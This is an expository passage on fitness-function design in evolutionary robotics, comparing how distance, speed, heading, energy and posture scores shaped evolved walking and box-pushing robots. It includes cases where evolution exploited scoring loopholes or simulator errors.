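Distance covered is a standard example of a behavioral measure in fitness space, but Nelson and colleagues place it at the opposite end of their ranking from behavioral functions. Floreano and Urzelai recommend behavioral functions to anyone who wants robots to organise themselves. In the survey, behavioral functions contain more of the designer's solution than any other class except training data, so a reader who applied the survey's definition to Floreano and Urzelai's advice would choose the wrong kind of function.

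Wheel speed is behavioral in both senses, though for different reasons. Floreano and Urzelai treat the state of the motors as an effect of the controller. Nelson and colleagues treat it as part of the robot's method, since wheels can turn without taking the robot anywhere useful. The Lausanne formula for driving round a corridor is therefore behavioral under both definitions. Later writers have not always followed Floreano and Urzelai here. Silva and colleagues, explaining fitness space, give wheel speed in a navigation task as an example of a functional measure. On that reading, the two vocabularies no longer overlap and are almost exact opposites.

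The other axes of fitness space don't match the ranking closely either. A function's class doesn't depend on whether the robot can take the measurement itself. A camera outside the arena might measure how far a ball moved, while a robot's own clock can measure how long it escaped a predator, and Nelson and colleagues call both scores aggregate. The explicit-implicit axis matches the ranking better, since a function with many terms often contains a lot of knowledge, but a function with few terms can too. One whose only term rewards a prescribed leg rhythm has few constraints, yet it specifies in detail how the robot should walk.

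### The same score can belong to different classes

To illustrate tailored functions, Nelson and colleagues imagine a robot that has to reach a light. A reward for arriving is an outcome term, and a reward for pointing towards the light is a method term, because a robot among obstacles may have to face the other way. Later in the survey, they classify as tailored a function from an experiment by Ulrich Nehmzow (2002), which scored robots only on the time they spent facing a light. Facing the light was the task in that experiment, so the function measured the outcome. In the first example, the same measurement describes a method, so a function that used it alone would be behavioral.

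Nelson and colleagues point out that using distance to a goal as a measure of partial success assumes that closer is better, so the measure is less neutral than it appears. Suppose a robot starts at the closed end of a passage, with a light one metre away behind the wall, and the only way to the light first takes it two metres away. A robot that never moves finishes one metre from the light. A robot that has learned to leave the passage, but not yet to come round the other side, may finish two metres away and score worse, so evolution would select against the first half of the solution.

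This does not always happen. Parker and Georgescu (2005) rewarded a LEGO robot for finishing close to a light hidden by many obstacles. After 350 generations in simulation, the best program found the light in all 15 trials on the real robot. They measured the distance only at the end of each trial, so a robot could move away from the light without penalty as long as it got there in time. A score that added up the distance at every moment would have penalized the detour.

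Designers can also correct the assumption by adding more knowledge. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) describes a fitness function based on A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route around obstacles. The researchers evolved both bodies and controllers for navigation, and in most cases the new function produced fitter robots than one based on simple distance. But its performance varied so much that they judged the results inconclusive.

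The classification of path length similarly depends on the task. Hoffmann and Montealegre (2001) scored a LEGO robot on the length of the path it drove around a circuit with small obstacles along the walls, as measured by an odometer on a swivel wheel. Nelson and colleagues classify this score as aggregate, provided that the task is simply to keep moving. If the task is to explore, path length is a method term, because it rewards driving, which the designer assumes will lead to new places. A robot that drives ten metres down a corridor and a robot that drives ten times round a one-metre loop have the same path length, but the second has seen almost nothing.

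With several objectives, the wording of the task can change the class of an entire set of scores. Barlow and colleagues (2005) evolved flight controllers that had to find a beacon and circle it. After 200 generations of selecting only for closeness to the beacon, they used four separate scores:

- approaching the beacon
- staying close to it once in range
- flying level on the way there
- avoiding sharp changes in roll

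The last two objectives are method terms if the task is just to find the beacon and circle it. But if the task includes flying there level and circling smoothly, all four describe the outcome, and the set is aggregate. Nelson and colleagues accept this argument, but add that a designer needs considerable knowledge of the solution to choose the four objectives and write a formula for each.

Nobody can classify a fitness function from its formula alone, because a researcher could make almost any function count as aggregate by declaring that the task is whatever the function measures. Comparing the knowledge in two functions makes sense only if both projects had the same task, described in the same words before anyone wrote either function.

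Nelson and colleagues have a rule for very simple tasks, where the task and the response of the motors to the sensors are the same thing. They call these functions behavioral. One example comes from Banzhaf and colleagues (1997), who evolved a Khepera to follow an object by keeping the total reading of its four front sensors close to a fixed number. But the survey does not apply its definitions consistently. It lists a function by Marocco and Floreano (2002) as tailored, although that function contains nothing but wheel speeds:

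$$f = (v_l + v_r) - |v_l - v_r|$$

A function made up only of method terms is behavioral by the survey's own definition, and the survey classifies the very similar Lausanne formula as behavioral.

The survey's formulas are also simplified. Nelson and colleagues rewrote them in a common notation, left out some details and reconstructed a few formulas from verbal descriptions. For example, they give Ziegler and Banzhaf's (2001) function for moving without hitting obstacles as just the difference between the two wheel speeds, with smaller differences scoring better. Under this formula, a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. But the survey reports that working controllers evolved in 160 generations, so something outside the formula presumably kept the robots moving.

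### Does more knowledge help?

Nelson and colleagues prefer functions that contain little knowledge of the solution because the robots then have more to discover for themselves. Few researchers have directly tested whether such functions also produce better robots. That requires evolving robots for the same task with different fitness functions and comparing the results.

In *Fitness functions for evolving box-pushing behaviour* (2000), Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper, Kortmann and Postma simulated a Khepera robot in a corridor with a box to push. Wahde's course chapter *Evolutionary robotics* (2007) describes the controller as a simple neural network with 15 inputs connected directly to the two motors: eight from the proximity sensors, six for the differences between neighbouring sensors, and one constant.

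The four fitness functions covered every combination of two choices. A function could score the trial as a whole or add up scores from each time step, and it could use exact positions or only the robot's own sensors.

| | Judged over the whole trial | Added up at each time step |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact positions** | Distance the box moved, minus half the final gap between box and robot | Similar measures of the box's movement and the gap, taken step by step |
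| **Robot's own sensors** | Readings of the front proximity sensors and the light sensors | Front proximity readings, wheel speed and straightness |

The function at the top left is the simplest, and Nelson and colleagues judge that it contains the least knowledge of the task. It still includes the designers' decision that a good pusher stays close to its box. A robot that moves the box 50 centimetres scores 47 if it finishes 6 centimetres from the box, but only 30 if it finishes 40 centimetres away. The score has no term for the direction of the push, even though Nelson and colleagues describe the task as pushing the box towards a light. The light stood at the end of the corridor, and the walls would have stopped a box from going far in most other directions.

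With populations of 30, evolution settled on a solution within 250 generations under all four functions. The researchers also scored each set of evolved robots on the other three functions. The robots evolved with the simplest function did best, and according to Nelson and colleagues, only those robots were demonstrated on a real Khepera.

Accounts of the other robots differ. Nelson and colleagues report that all four functions produced reasonably competent controllers, but Wahde reports that the function at the bottom right did not do very well because it rewarded robots for pushing against a wall with their wheels slipping. The designers had used high front-sensor readings as a sign that the robot was pushing the box, but proximity sensors also respond to walls. A robot pressed against a wall with both wheels spinning forward at full speed therefore has high front-sensor readings and receives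 the maximum score for speed and straightness.

That failure cannot show that knowledge in general is harmful, because the functions also differed in what they could measure. The simplest function used the exact position of the box, so a wall could not be mistaken for one. The two functions in the top row are a fairer comparison because both used exact positions. The one on the right adds the assumption that a good robot makes progress at every step. If it counts every movement of the box, a robot that pushes the box 20 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres back scores 40 for movement, while the whole-trial function gives it zero. Wahde suggests another reason for the difference: robots judged over the whole trial could explore more freely because an occasional bad move was not penalised. For example, a robot may need to leave the box briefly to get behind it.

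The evidence for either explanation is thin. Nelson and colleagues say that the experiment did not produce "truly statistically significant results" that would apply more widely. They found only one other comparison worth discussing, between training in a single environment and training in a series of harder ones. That comparison had the same weakness and showed no clear advantage for either approach.

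In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015) tested the survey's ranking more directly. They evolved simulated robots using fitness functions from four of its classes, on tasks that included avoiding obstacles, driving to a goal, and returning to a goal periodically. They used NEAT, a method that evolves both the wiring of a neural network and the strengths of its connections. They compared how quickly evolution converged under each function and how well the best controllers could adapt, and scored the controllers across the different classes of function. They concluded that adding more a priori knowledge can make a task easier.

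They also warned against comparing studies that use different classes of fitness function. Suppose one team needs 50 generations to evolve a robot that returns to its charger, and another needs 500. The first team may have a better evolutionary algorithm, or its fitness function may contain more information about how to reach the charger. A reader can't tell which without knowing the class of each function.

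van Leeuwen, Vreeken and Koopman, in *Evolving vision-based navigation on wheeled robots*, reached a similar conclusion in a smaller comparison. They evolved networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, to steer a wheeled robot around an arena with random patterns on its walls. One of their two fitness functions rewarded the desired navigation more explicitly. From the robots that evolved, they concluded that more explicit rewards "may result in better behaviour".

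These findings are compatible with the box-pushing result, partly because Hamann and Divband Soorati's conclusion concerns how hard the task is, while the box-pushing experiment compared the final robots. A fitness function can make a task easier to learn, so that evolution reaches a working solution sooner, and still lead to a worse final robot than a simpler function would.

The knowledge a designer builds into a fitness function also has to be correct. In a corridor with walls, high readings on the front sensors are a poor sign that a robot is pushing a box, and rewarding them let robots score well without moving anything. A more reliable sign of pushing might have helped.

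Some tasks need less help from the fitness function than others. A robot with random connections can bump into a box by accident, and even a small push earns it some fitness under the simplest function. Repeatedly returning to a goal is much less likely to happen by chance. The beacon experiment by Trianni and López-Ibáñez fits this pattern, since the extra score for visits made the three-robot version work but had little effect on the easier two-robot one.

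## Rewarding distance and speed in walking robots

The simplest score for a walking robot is the distance it covers. This score seldom causes the bootstrap problem, because even random twitching may move a robot a few millimetres. However, it rewards any movement that changes the robot's position, including movements other than walking.

### What counts as distance

A designer first has to decide what to measure. Nelson and colleagues describe a fitness function from 2004, written for a small wheeled robot, that combined three kinds of distance:

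$$F = c_1 d_{net} + c_2 d_{max} + c_3 d_{path} - c_4 B_{stuck}$$

Net distance, $d_{net}$, is the straight-line distance from the robot's starting point to its final position. $d_{max}$ is the furthest the robot got from the start at any moment, and $d_{path}$ is the length of the route it took. $B_{stuck}$ is 1 if the robot got permanently stuck and 0 if it didn't, and the constants are weights. Other designers count only progress in a direction chosen beforehand.

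The table compares these measures, in metres, for five idealised robots. Each covers one metre of ground in a ten-second trial.

| Robot | Net distance | Path length | Greatest distance | Progress in the set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight in the set direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks straight at right angles to it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walks once round a circle | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
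| Walks half a metre out and half a metre back | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Topples forward and lies still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Path length gives all five robots the same score, so it does little to discourage circling. Circling takes no special skill, because a robot curves whenever its strides are longer on one side than on the other. Net distance gives no credit for a complete lap, but the score depends on when the trial stops. If it stopped after five seconds, the circling robot would be halfway round and 0.32 metres from its start. Scoring the greatest distance from the start removes that element of luck, and Karl Sims used this measure to favor straight swimming over circling in his simulated swimmers. It still gives credit to a robot that lurches forward and then slides back.

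Average speed is one of these distances divided by time. If every trial lasts equally long, speed and distance rank robots the same way. The rankings can differ if a trial ends when the robot falls. A robot that lunges half a metre in one second and then falls averages 0.5 metres per second, five times the speed of a robot that walks steadily for ten seconds and covers one metre.

Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for progress in a set direction. Its fitness was the forward position of the center of its body after 400 time steps, divided by a constant that does not affect the ranking. The controllers had inputs for the robot's velocity and heading, but many of the good ones had no connections from those inputs and kept the robot on course without sensing its direction. This can work if every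 trial starts from the same pose on flat ground, but such a robot cannot correct its course if something turns it around.

### Falling instead of walking

On every measure in the table, a robot that topples scores as well as one that walks in the set direction. Sims met this problem in 1994, when he began evolving his block creatures to move over land. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution could change the bodies as well as the controllers, and instead of the clever limbs or snake-like motions he had hoped for, it produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults, which carried them further.

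When robots are rewarded for distance or average speed, the length of the trial can determine whether selection favors walking or falling forward. A thin, rigid body two metres tall with its weight spread evenly has its center of mass one metre above the ground. If it topples about its base, its center of mass ends up one metre further forward. Over a ten-second trial, that is an average of 0.1 metres per second, the same score as a robot that walks steadily at that speed, so selection favors neither. In a five-second trial, the toppling robot wins by 1 metre to 0.5. In a 30-second trial, the walker wins by 3 metres to 1.

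A walker matches the distance gained by falling after a time equal to the length of the fall divided by its walking speed. Falling robots compete with the walkers already in the population, and the early ones are slow. At 0.01 metres per second, a walker needs 100 seconds to match a one-metre fall. Falling is also easy to improve gradually when evolution controls the body. A body that is 10 percent taller falls 10 percent further, whereas a first proper step requires several joints to move in the right order.

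Longer trials help, but they require much more simulation. Sims typically used 300 creatures, and his runs lasted up to 100 generations. Adding ten seconds to each trial would add about 83 hours of simulated time to a 100-generation run.

Sims instead let each creature fall before rewarding its motion. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's center of mass stopped sinking, so that tall creatures could not gain speed by falling once the reward began.

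Macinnes and Di Paolo took a similar precaution in 2004. They evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated robots, scored them on net distance, and built the best one from LEGO and servo motors. Each measured trial followed a settling period, so that a robot gained nothing by falling. Nelson and colleagues report that evolution took about 2,000 generations and that the real robot crawled about 14 centimetres per minute. The simulated version covered about twice that distance in the same number of controller updates. At 28 centimetres per minute, a robot needs more than 20 seconds to crawl ten centimetres. Without the settling period, it might well have scored lower than robots that gained that distance by falling.

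Nelson and colleagues note that this score would be aggregate without the settling period, which makes it tailored "to a small degree". The period adds one piece of the designers' knowledge, that falling doesn't count as walking.

A settling period removes only the energy that a body has stored before the trial. In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine and found much the same problem in water, where there is no ground to fall onto. They scored swimmers on how far the center of mass moved, and evolution often produced creatures that pushed once and then drifted to a halt. A single push beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population then often failed to find anything better. Repeated pushes would have scored higher, but few mutations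 turned a single push into repeated ones.

Sims had given extra weight to a swimmer's speed near the end of the trial. Taylor and Massey found that this helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often on creatures that pushed once and then coasted, possibly because a coasting creature may be the fastest even at the end if the others can barely swim. Taylor and Massey suspected that longer trials would sometimes have helped too. They tried trials of 10 to 50 simulated seconds, but no length could guarantee that a creature would keep swimming after the trial.

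Their method of saving computing time may have made matters worse. They stopped a trial after a third of its length if the creature had not moved. They stopped it halfway if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the weakest creature carried over unchanged from the previous generation had covered in a full trial. A creature that makes a single push at the start passes both checks, while one that takes a long time to get going may fail them.

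### Which part of the body to follow

A walking robot has many moving parts, so the designer must also choose how to define its position. Taylor and Massey usually used the center of mass. Some of their creatures exploited this by starting the trial folded up and then unfolding in one direction, which moved the center of mass without any swimming. The researchers also tried scoring the distance moved by whichever body part moved least, so that a creature that unfolded while one part stayed still would score nothing.

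Scoring a single body part can create its own loophole. Lehman and colleagues report that, in an experiment on jumping, Peter Krcah first scored simulated creatures on the greatest height of their center of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them on how high they raised the block that had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head that kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Some of these tall creatures scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers without jumping.

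Taylor and Massey thought careful enough design could rule out each unwanted behavior, but they were uneasy about how much detail this required. They had wanted a system that could produce creatures from a general description of the desired behavior. They considered that goal partly achieved, because a plain distance score sometimes produced good swimmers and crawlers.

### Keeping a walker on course

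Steady walking is not enough if the robot keeps turning. Wolff and Nordin (2001) evolved gaits for a two-legged robot with a score that combines speed and heading, and Hornby and colleagues (2005) used a very similar one for Sony's four-legged AIBO. Nelson and colleagues summarise both as

$$F = v\,D(\theta)$$

where *v* is the robot's average speed during the trial and *D*(θ) is higher the less its heading changes. Because the terms are multiplied, as in the Lausanne formula, a robot that turns sharply scores badly even if it is fast, and one that stands still facing forward scores zero.

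Both robots took the measurements used to score them. The AIBO used images from the camera in its head, and the two-legged robot used vision and infrared sensors. The AIBO's gait did not respond to the camera images, so evolution had to find a gait that went straight without visual correction.

The heading term describes how the robot moves, so it is a method term. A robot's heading is the direction it faces, which may not be the direction it travels. A robot that walked sideways would keep its heading perfectly, and the formula as summarised would give it the full score for straightness.

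Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, measured the direction of travel instead. They worked with robots built from interchangeable modules, whose shapes can be so irregular that it isn't obvious how to make them go straight. In outline, their score is

$$F = S\left(\frac{P}{1+\delta} - wE\right)$$

- *P* is the distance travelled in the target direction.
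- *δ* is the angle between the target direction and the line from start to finish.
- *E* is the distance between the robot's final position and the ideal path.
- *S* is the net distance divided by the path length, so it is 1 for a perfectly straight route.
- *w* sets the penalty for ending up to one side.

A score based on progress alone hardly penalises a small error of direction. A robot that walks one metre at 10 degrees off the target direction makes only 1.5 percent less progress, but it finishes 17 centimetres to one side. Lan and colleagues' score penalises this error twice, by dividing the progress by 1 + *δ* and by subtracting a penalty for the sideways distance. *S* penalises detours. It halves the score of a robot that walks two metres to reach a point one metre away.

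Lan and colleagues tested three simulated robots, called the spider, the gecko and their "baby", whose body combined features of the other two. Each trial lasted 60 seconds. The learning method began with a statistical technique that predicts which settings are worth trying, then switched to evolution. A run of 1,500 trials took about an hour of computing. They estimated that the same run would take several days on a physical robot.

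The score rewarded only walking straight ahead, but the physical robots could later walk to targets on either side and follow a moving one because the designers had written a steering rule. When the camera detected a target on the left, the controller weakened the joints on the left side of the body, and it did the reverse for a target on the right. The learning method only had to find the 13 to 18 connection weights that made each body walk.

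The physical spider wobbled as it walked because its midline runs along two of its limbs, so it can hardly move forward without zigzagging. If the measured path includes every wobble, the straightness factor lowers the score of even the best gait for that body. This does no harm when choosing among controllers for a single robot, since they all have the same handicap. But if researchers used the score to compare bodies, the spider would score lower than a smoother robot that reached its target just as quickly.

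### Ways of moving that nobody planned

Unlike creatures that fall over, some have scored well by moving in ways that real physics would not allow, as several cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection show. Sims's first simulator calculated motion in a simple way that became inaccurate when parts moved fast. Some of his swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video whose outtakes show other "unexpected methods of cheating".

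Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved soft-bodied robots. To save time, their simulator used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a large step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

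A better definition of distance would not have prevented this, because the robots did cover the distance in the simulated world. The designer has to change the simulator or add a rule that disqualifies certain movements. Taylor and Massey needed such a rule because some creatures moved so violently that the physics engine failed and the creatures' body parts flew in all directions. They stopped a trial when they detected this or when a creature had triggered too many of the engine's warnings.

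Some unplanned gaits are legitimate. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could quickly find one that still worked after damage. In simulation, they searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but evolution produced a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues explain that this gait qualified because the measurements excluded the first few tenths of a second, so that they would describe the settled gait and not the starting position. Ignoring the start of a trial can prevent a creature from being rewarded for falling, but here it gave the robot time to turn over.

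These stories show what can happen but not how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 of the best from 90 submissions, so the collection favors surprises. Still, they believe the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

### What distance and speed achieved on real robots

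Some projects added terms for posture or energy, but others got physical robots moving by scoring only distance or speed. The table lists these simpler projects alongside those that added a settling period or a heading term.

| Researchers | Robot | Score | What evolution could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earon and colleagues (2000) | Six-legged robot | Distance on a treadmill | Lookup tables that control the gait |
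| Lipson and Pollack (2000) | Machines of bars and actuators | Distance | Body and neural network |
| Wolff and Nordin (2001) | Two-legged robot | Speed × heading | 12 settings of a working gait |
| Macinnes and Di Paolo (2004) | LEGO and servo robots | Distance after settling | Body and neural network |
| Zykov and colleagues (2004) | Six-legged pneumatic robot | Distance, from an overhead camera | Settings of a gait program |
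| Chernova and Veloso (2004) | AIBO | Average speed | 12 settings of a gait |
| Hornby and colleagues (2005) | AIBO | Speed × heading | Settings of a gait |

Earon and colleagues evolved working gaits in 23 generations of 30 controllers. If each controller walked once per generation, that is 690 walks, few enough to carry out on the robot itself. Chernova and Veloso also evolved gaits on the physical robot, and their AIBO walked 20 percent faster than it did with the best hand-tuned settings.

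That comparison is good evidence that evolution with a plain speed score can adjust a gait better than people can, but much weaker evidence that it can produce walking from nothing. In four of the seven projects, evolution adjusted only the settings of a ready-made gait, which already moved the legs in a repeating pattern. Wolff and Nordin began with the most complete gait, a hand-written one that already worked, so Nelson and colleagues describe the result as optimization.

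Nelson and colleagues class the fitness scores used by Zykov's and Chernova's teams as aggregate. But this ranking doesn't cover the gait program, where the designers had put much of what they knew about walking.

The ready-made parts also help explain why such simple scores worked. Evolution could not make an AIBO taller, so it could not keep raising the score by making the robot fall farther, as it did with Sims's creatures. Five of the seven projects ran their trials on the physical robot, where there were no simulator errors to exploit. Earon's treadmill presumably discouraged circling too, since a robot that turned far enough would have walked off the belt.

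Lipson and Pollack gave evolution much more freedom by letting it change the whole body. Their simulator probably prevented creatures from gaining distance by falling or by coasting after a single push. Taylor and Massey explain that it treated every frame of the motion as a stable, balanced position, so creatures could not build up momentum. This made the simulator efficient, and it was accurate enough for slow movements such as crawling. The machines that Lipson and Pollack built moved much as their simulated versions had, although the measurements differed because the physics was simplified.

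Taylor and Massey let both the body and the controller evolve, but they made repetitive movements more likely from the start by biasing the random generation of controllers towards components that produce regular waves. They also changed the joints so that the controller set an angle for each joint to turn towards, rather than applying a force directly as in Sims's system. In their early experiments, useful movements evolved much faster with the new joints.

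## Adding energy, posture and stability terms

A gait that covers a lot of ground can still be useless on a real robot. It may overload the motors, scrape the body along the floor, or end in a fall just after the trial stops. Distance alone does not measure these problems, so many designers of walking robots added fitness terms for energy use, body tilt, belly contact, vertical torso movement, and falls.

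Designers add these terms for different reasons. An energy term is usually what Doncieux and Mouret call a goal refiner, because the designer wants an energy-efficient gait even if a less efficient one goes further. A term for keeping the belly off the floor may be only a process helper, included because a robot that holds its body up is more likely to evolve walking.

### Gomi and Ide's four factors

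Gomi and Ide (1998), in *Evolution of gaits of a legged robot*, evolved gaits from scratch on a physical robot. Each generation consisted of 50 control programs, which took turns running the same machine and competed on their gait and their ability to lift the body. Nelson and colleagues call the fitness function one of the most complicated in the literature on legged walking, and summarise it as

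$$F = S\,(1-C)\,B\,(1-T)$$

- *S* counts the strides, or cycles of leg movement.
- *C* measures how far the commands to the leg motors exceed the current that the motors can take.
- *B* is higher the less the body tilts.
- *T* counts the times the body sinks low enough to scrape the floor.

The survey calls the robot a hexapod in its text but an octopod in a table. It almost certainly had eight legs, since it was named OCT-1b and later work on walking robots also calls it an octopod.

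Efficient gaits evolved within 50 generations. If each program ran once per generation, one machine ran up to 2,500 trials, so the current term may have protected the experiment as well as improving the gait.

The formula has no term for distance. To see what it rewards instead, suppose each factor ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives invented values for five robots, the product of the four factors and, for comparison, their average.

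| Robot | *S* | 1 − *C* | *B* | 1 − *T* | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks steadily | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | **0.65** | 0.90 |
| Walks faster but overloads its motors | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | **0.36** | 0.83 |
| Walks while scraping its belly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.06** | 0.68 |
| Stands still | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0.75 |
| Steps on the spot | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | **0.65** | 0.90 |

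A robot that stands still scores perfectly on current, balance and belly clearance. If Gomi and Ide had averaged the factors, it would have scored higher than a robot that walked while scraping its belly, even though the walking robot is much closer to a good gait. Multiplying by the number of strides removes that advantage.

As the last row shows, a robot that steps on the spot still scores as well as one that walks, like the dancing robots in Floreano and Urzelai's thought experiment. Multiplying the terms does not fix this. Gomi and Ide describe their function as favoring early cooperation between the legs "for efficient forward motion", and the full version may contain details that the summary leaves out. In practice, a robot that moves its legs in a coordinated cycle with its belly raised will often travel, and counting strides requires no overhead camera or treadmill.

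All four factors describe how the robot moves, so Nelson and colleagues class the function as behavioral. They contrast it with projects that evolved gaits using distance alone, such as Earon's six-legged robot on its treadmill. The comparison shows that a designer can get a robot to walk without the extra terms, but not that the resulting gaits were as level or as easy on the motors, because Earon's score measured neither.

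### Why an energy penalty can favor standing still

Some designers have rewarded motor activity and others have penalised it. Filliat and colleagues rewarded leg motor activation as well as distance in the first stage of their experiment. Floreano and Urzelai's imaginary *f*₂ likewise gave the most credit to motors that received the most current. Gomi and Ide instead penalised excessive current.

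Both choices can be reasonable at different stages. Most random controllers hardly move the legs, so any activity is progress at first, but unnecessary activity wastes energy once a robot can walk. Gomi and Ide's term suits early controllers fairly well because, at least according to the survey's summary, it applies no penalty until the motors exceed their limit.

A plain energy penalty applies from the first twitch. Suppose the score is

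$$F = \text{distance in metres} - 0.2 \times \text{energy}$$

A beginner that moves 0.1 metres for one unit of energy scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, while a robot that stands still scores 0 and so has more offspring. A skilled walker that covers 2 metres for four units would score 1.2, but evolution has to reach that gait through clumsier ones. Every gait that covers less than 0.2 metres per unit of energy scores below standing still, so selection tends to remove the beginners whose descendants might have become good walkers.

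Lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.05 lets evolution start, because the beginner then scores 0.05 and beats the motionless robot. But it also changes which finished gait is best. A walker that covers 2.2 metres for seven units goes 10 percent further than the skilled walker but uses 75 percent more energy. It scores 0.8 against the skilled walker's 1.2 at a weight of 0.2, but wins by 1.85 to 1.8 at 0.05. A designer who wants both an easy start and an economical gait would have to raise the weight during evolution.

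Dividing distance by energy avoids choosing a weight. The beginner then scores 0.1 and the skilled walker 0.5. But a robot that slides forward one centimetre using a hundredth of a unit of energy scores 1, twice as much as the skilled walker, and going further at the same energy per metre would not raise its score.

### Walking on a fixed energy budget

A designer can avoid both problems by giving every robot the same amount of energy and scoring the distance it covers before the energy runs out. Any forward movement then scores higher than standing still, and among robots that use all their energy, the one that uses the least per metre goes furthest.

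Three researchers in Britain used this kind of score in 2003 to evolve a simulated human walk. They wanted to estimate, from little more than skeletal proportions, how much energy extinct relatives of humans spent on walking. They tested the method on modern human proportions first.

Their simulated body had a torso and two legs, each with a thigh, a calf and a foot. It could move only in a vertical plane, so it could not fall sideways. Its muscles bent and straightened the hips, knees and ankles, and a formula based on experiments with real muscle converted their activity into metabolic energy. The genome listed a duration and six muscle activations for each of five phases of movement, 35 numbers in all. The first two phases started the walk, and the other three then repeated, with left and right swapped each time.

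A trial ended when the body fell over or used up its energy, and the score was the distance the torso had moved forward. The formula had no term for posture or balance, so falling lowered the score only by preventing the walker from going farther.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the first population. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, which usually took about a week of computing.

| First population | Energy limit | Best distance | Best gait |
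|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random controllers | 5,000 joules | 4.5 m | No stable walk |
| The best 100 of 3 million random controllers | 5,000 joules | 7.6 m | Stable, on its toes with straight knees |
| 50 variants of one handmade step | 3,000 joules | 14.7 m | Stable, similar to a stiff human walk |

Once the last of these gaits had settled into a rhythm, it used about 200 joules per metre, within 15 percent of the figure of about 230 measured in people. Its speed was much less realistic, at 0.72 metres per second compared with about 1.3 for people walking at their most economical pace. The researchers suggested that the model walked slowly because its muscles had no springy parts and because the gait had to remain stable from a standing start.

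The match in energy use is encouraging but may be partly luck. The best run was still improving when the researchers stopped it. Any more improvement would have meant travelling farther on the same energy, putting the estimate even further below the human figure.

With the same scoring rule, different first populations led to best results ranging from a walker that eventually fell to one that covered more than three times the distance on less energy. The researchers had created the starting step for the most successful runs by working out through trial and error which muscles should act and for how long, which they found slow and laborious. The energy budget avoided penalising early individuals for attempting to walk, but it could not produce a first individual capable of taking a step.

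### Posture, bobbing and falls

Ending a trial at a fall is enough to favor stability if the robot would otherwise have gone further. Many designers also scored posture directly. Reeve (1999), in *Generating walking behaviours in legged robots*, evolved neural networks for a range of simulated walkers and compared several measures of fitness. Boeing (2002), in *Simulation of Biped Walking using Genetic Algorithms*, describes how Reeve started from the robot's average speed over five seconds and then built up longer versions:

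- "Forward not down" subtracts the average distance of the center of gravity below its starting height.
- The next version makes the fitness decay exponentially over the course of the simulation.
- A further version penalises any robot whose body touches the ground.
- Another checks that the neurons in the controller are active and have not become stuck on or off.
- The longest version also requires both the neurons and the legs to oscillate.

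The early additions concern the body's position, but the last two are functional terms in Floreano and Urzelai's sense because they concern activity inside the controller. According to Boeing, Reeve found that rewarding speed alone worked adequately but more complex fitness functions could improve the results.

Boeing adapted these ideas to evolve simulated two-legged robots. In the first phase, the score was the distance the robot moved forward minus the distance its center of gravity sank. This subtraction removes the reward for toppling. When a thin, rigid body topples, its center of gravity sinks as far as it moves forward, so the two distances cancel and being taller brings no benefit.

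The penalty can also discourage early attempts at walking, much as an energy penalty can. A robot that shuffles forward 5 centimetres but sinks 10 centimetres as its knees give way scores −5, while one that stands upright without moving scores 0.

In later phases, Boeing added terms for average speed and for straying from the intended path, and finally one for the distance between the robot's last position and the intended end point. The simulation also stopped a trial if the robot's body came too close to the ground or rose too far above it. Without the upper limit, robots could score well early on by jumping forwards. For two-legged robots, a head that tilted too far forwards reduced the score.

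Boeing chose to stop the trial rather than use Reeve's penalty for touching the ground because the same software also had to evolve snake-like robots, whose bodies may rest on the ground as they move. The user could set the details of the fitness function for each robot. A rule against belly contact suits only robots with legs long enough to hold their bodies up, so it is not a general principle of good movement.

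Stopping trials early also saves computing time. Boeing reports that Ziegler and colleagues stopped a walking robot as soon as it left an acceptable range around its planned path, for example by moving backwards. Their score was the squared difference between the robot's path and the planned one, in which the robot sped up, continued in a straight line and then slowed down. This score specifies far more of the walk than a penalty for sinking does.

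In 2004, Boeing and colleagues published a simpler score for a two-legged robot, which Nelson and colleagues summarise as

$$F = c_1 d - c_2 v_{down}$$

Here *d* is the distance travelled, $v_{down}$ is the average downward motion of the torso, and the constants are weights. The researchers penalized downward motion because they wanted a smoother gait. This penalty counts every dip, whereas a penalty on final height would miss the bobbing of a torso that dips three centimetres at every step and rises again. The controllers had no sensors, but the evolved gaits allowed both the simulated robot and a real one to balance and walk. Nelson and colleagues class the function as tailored because it combines an outcome term, distance, with a method term, downward motion.

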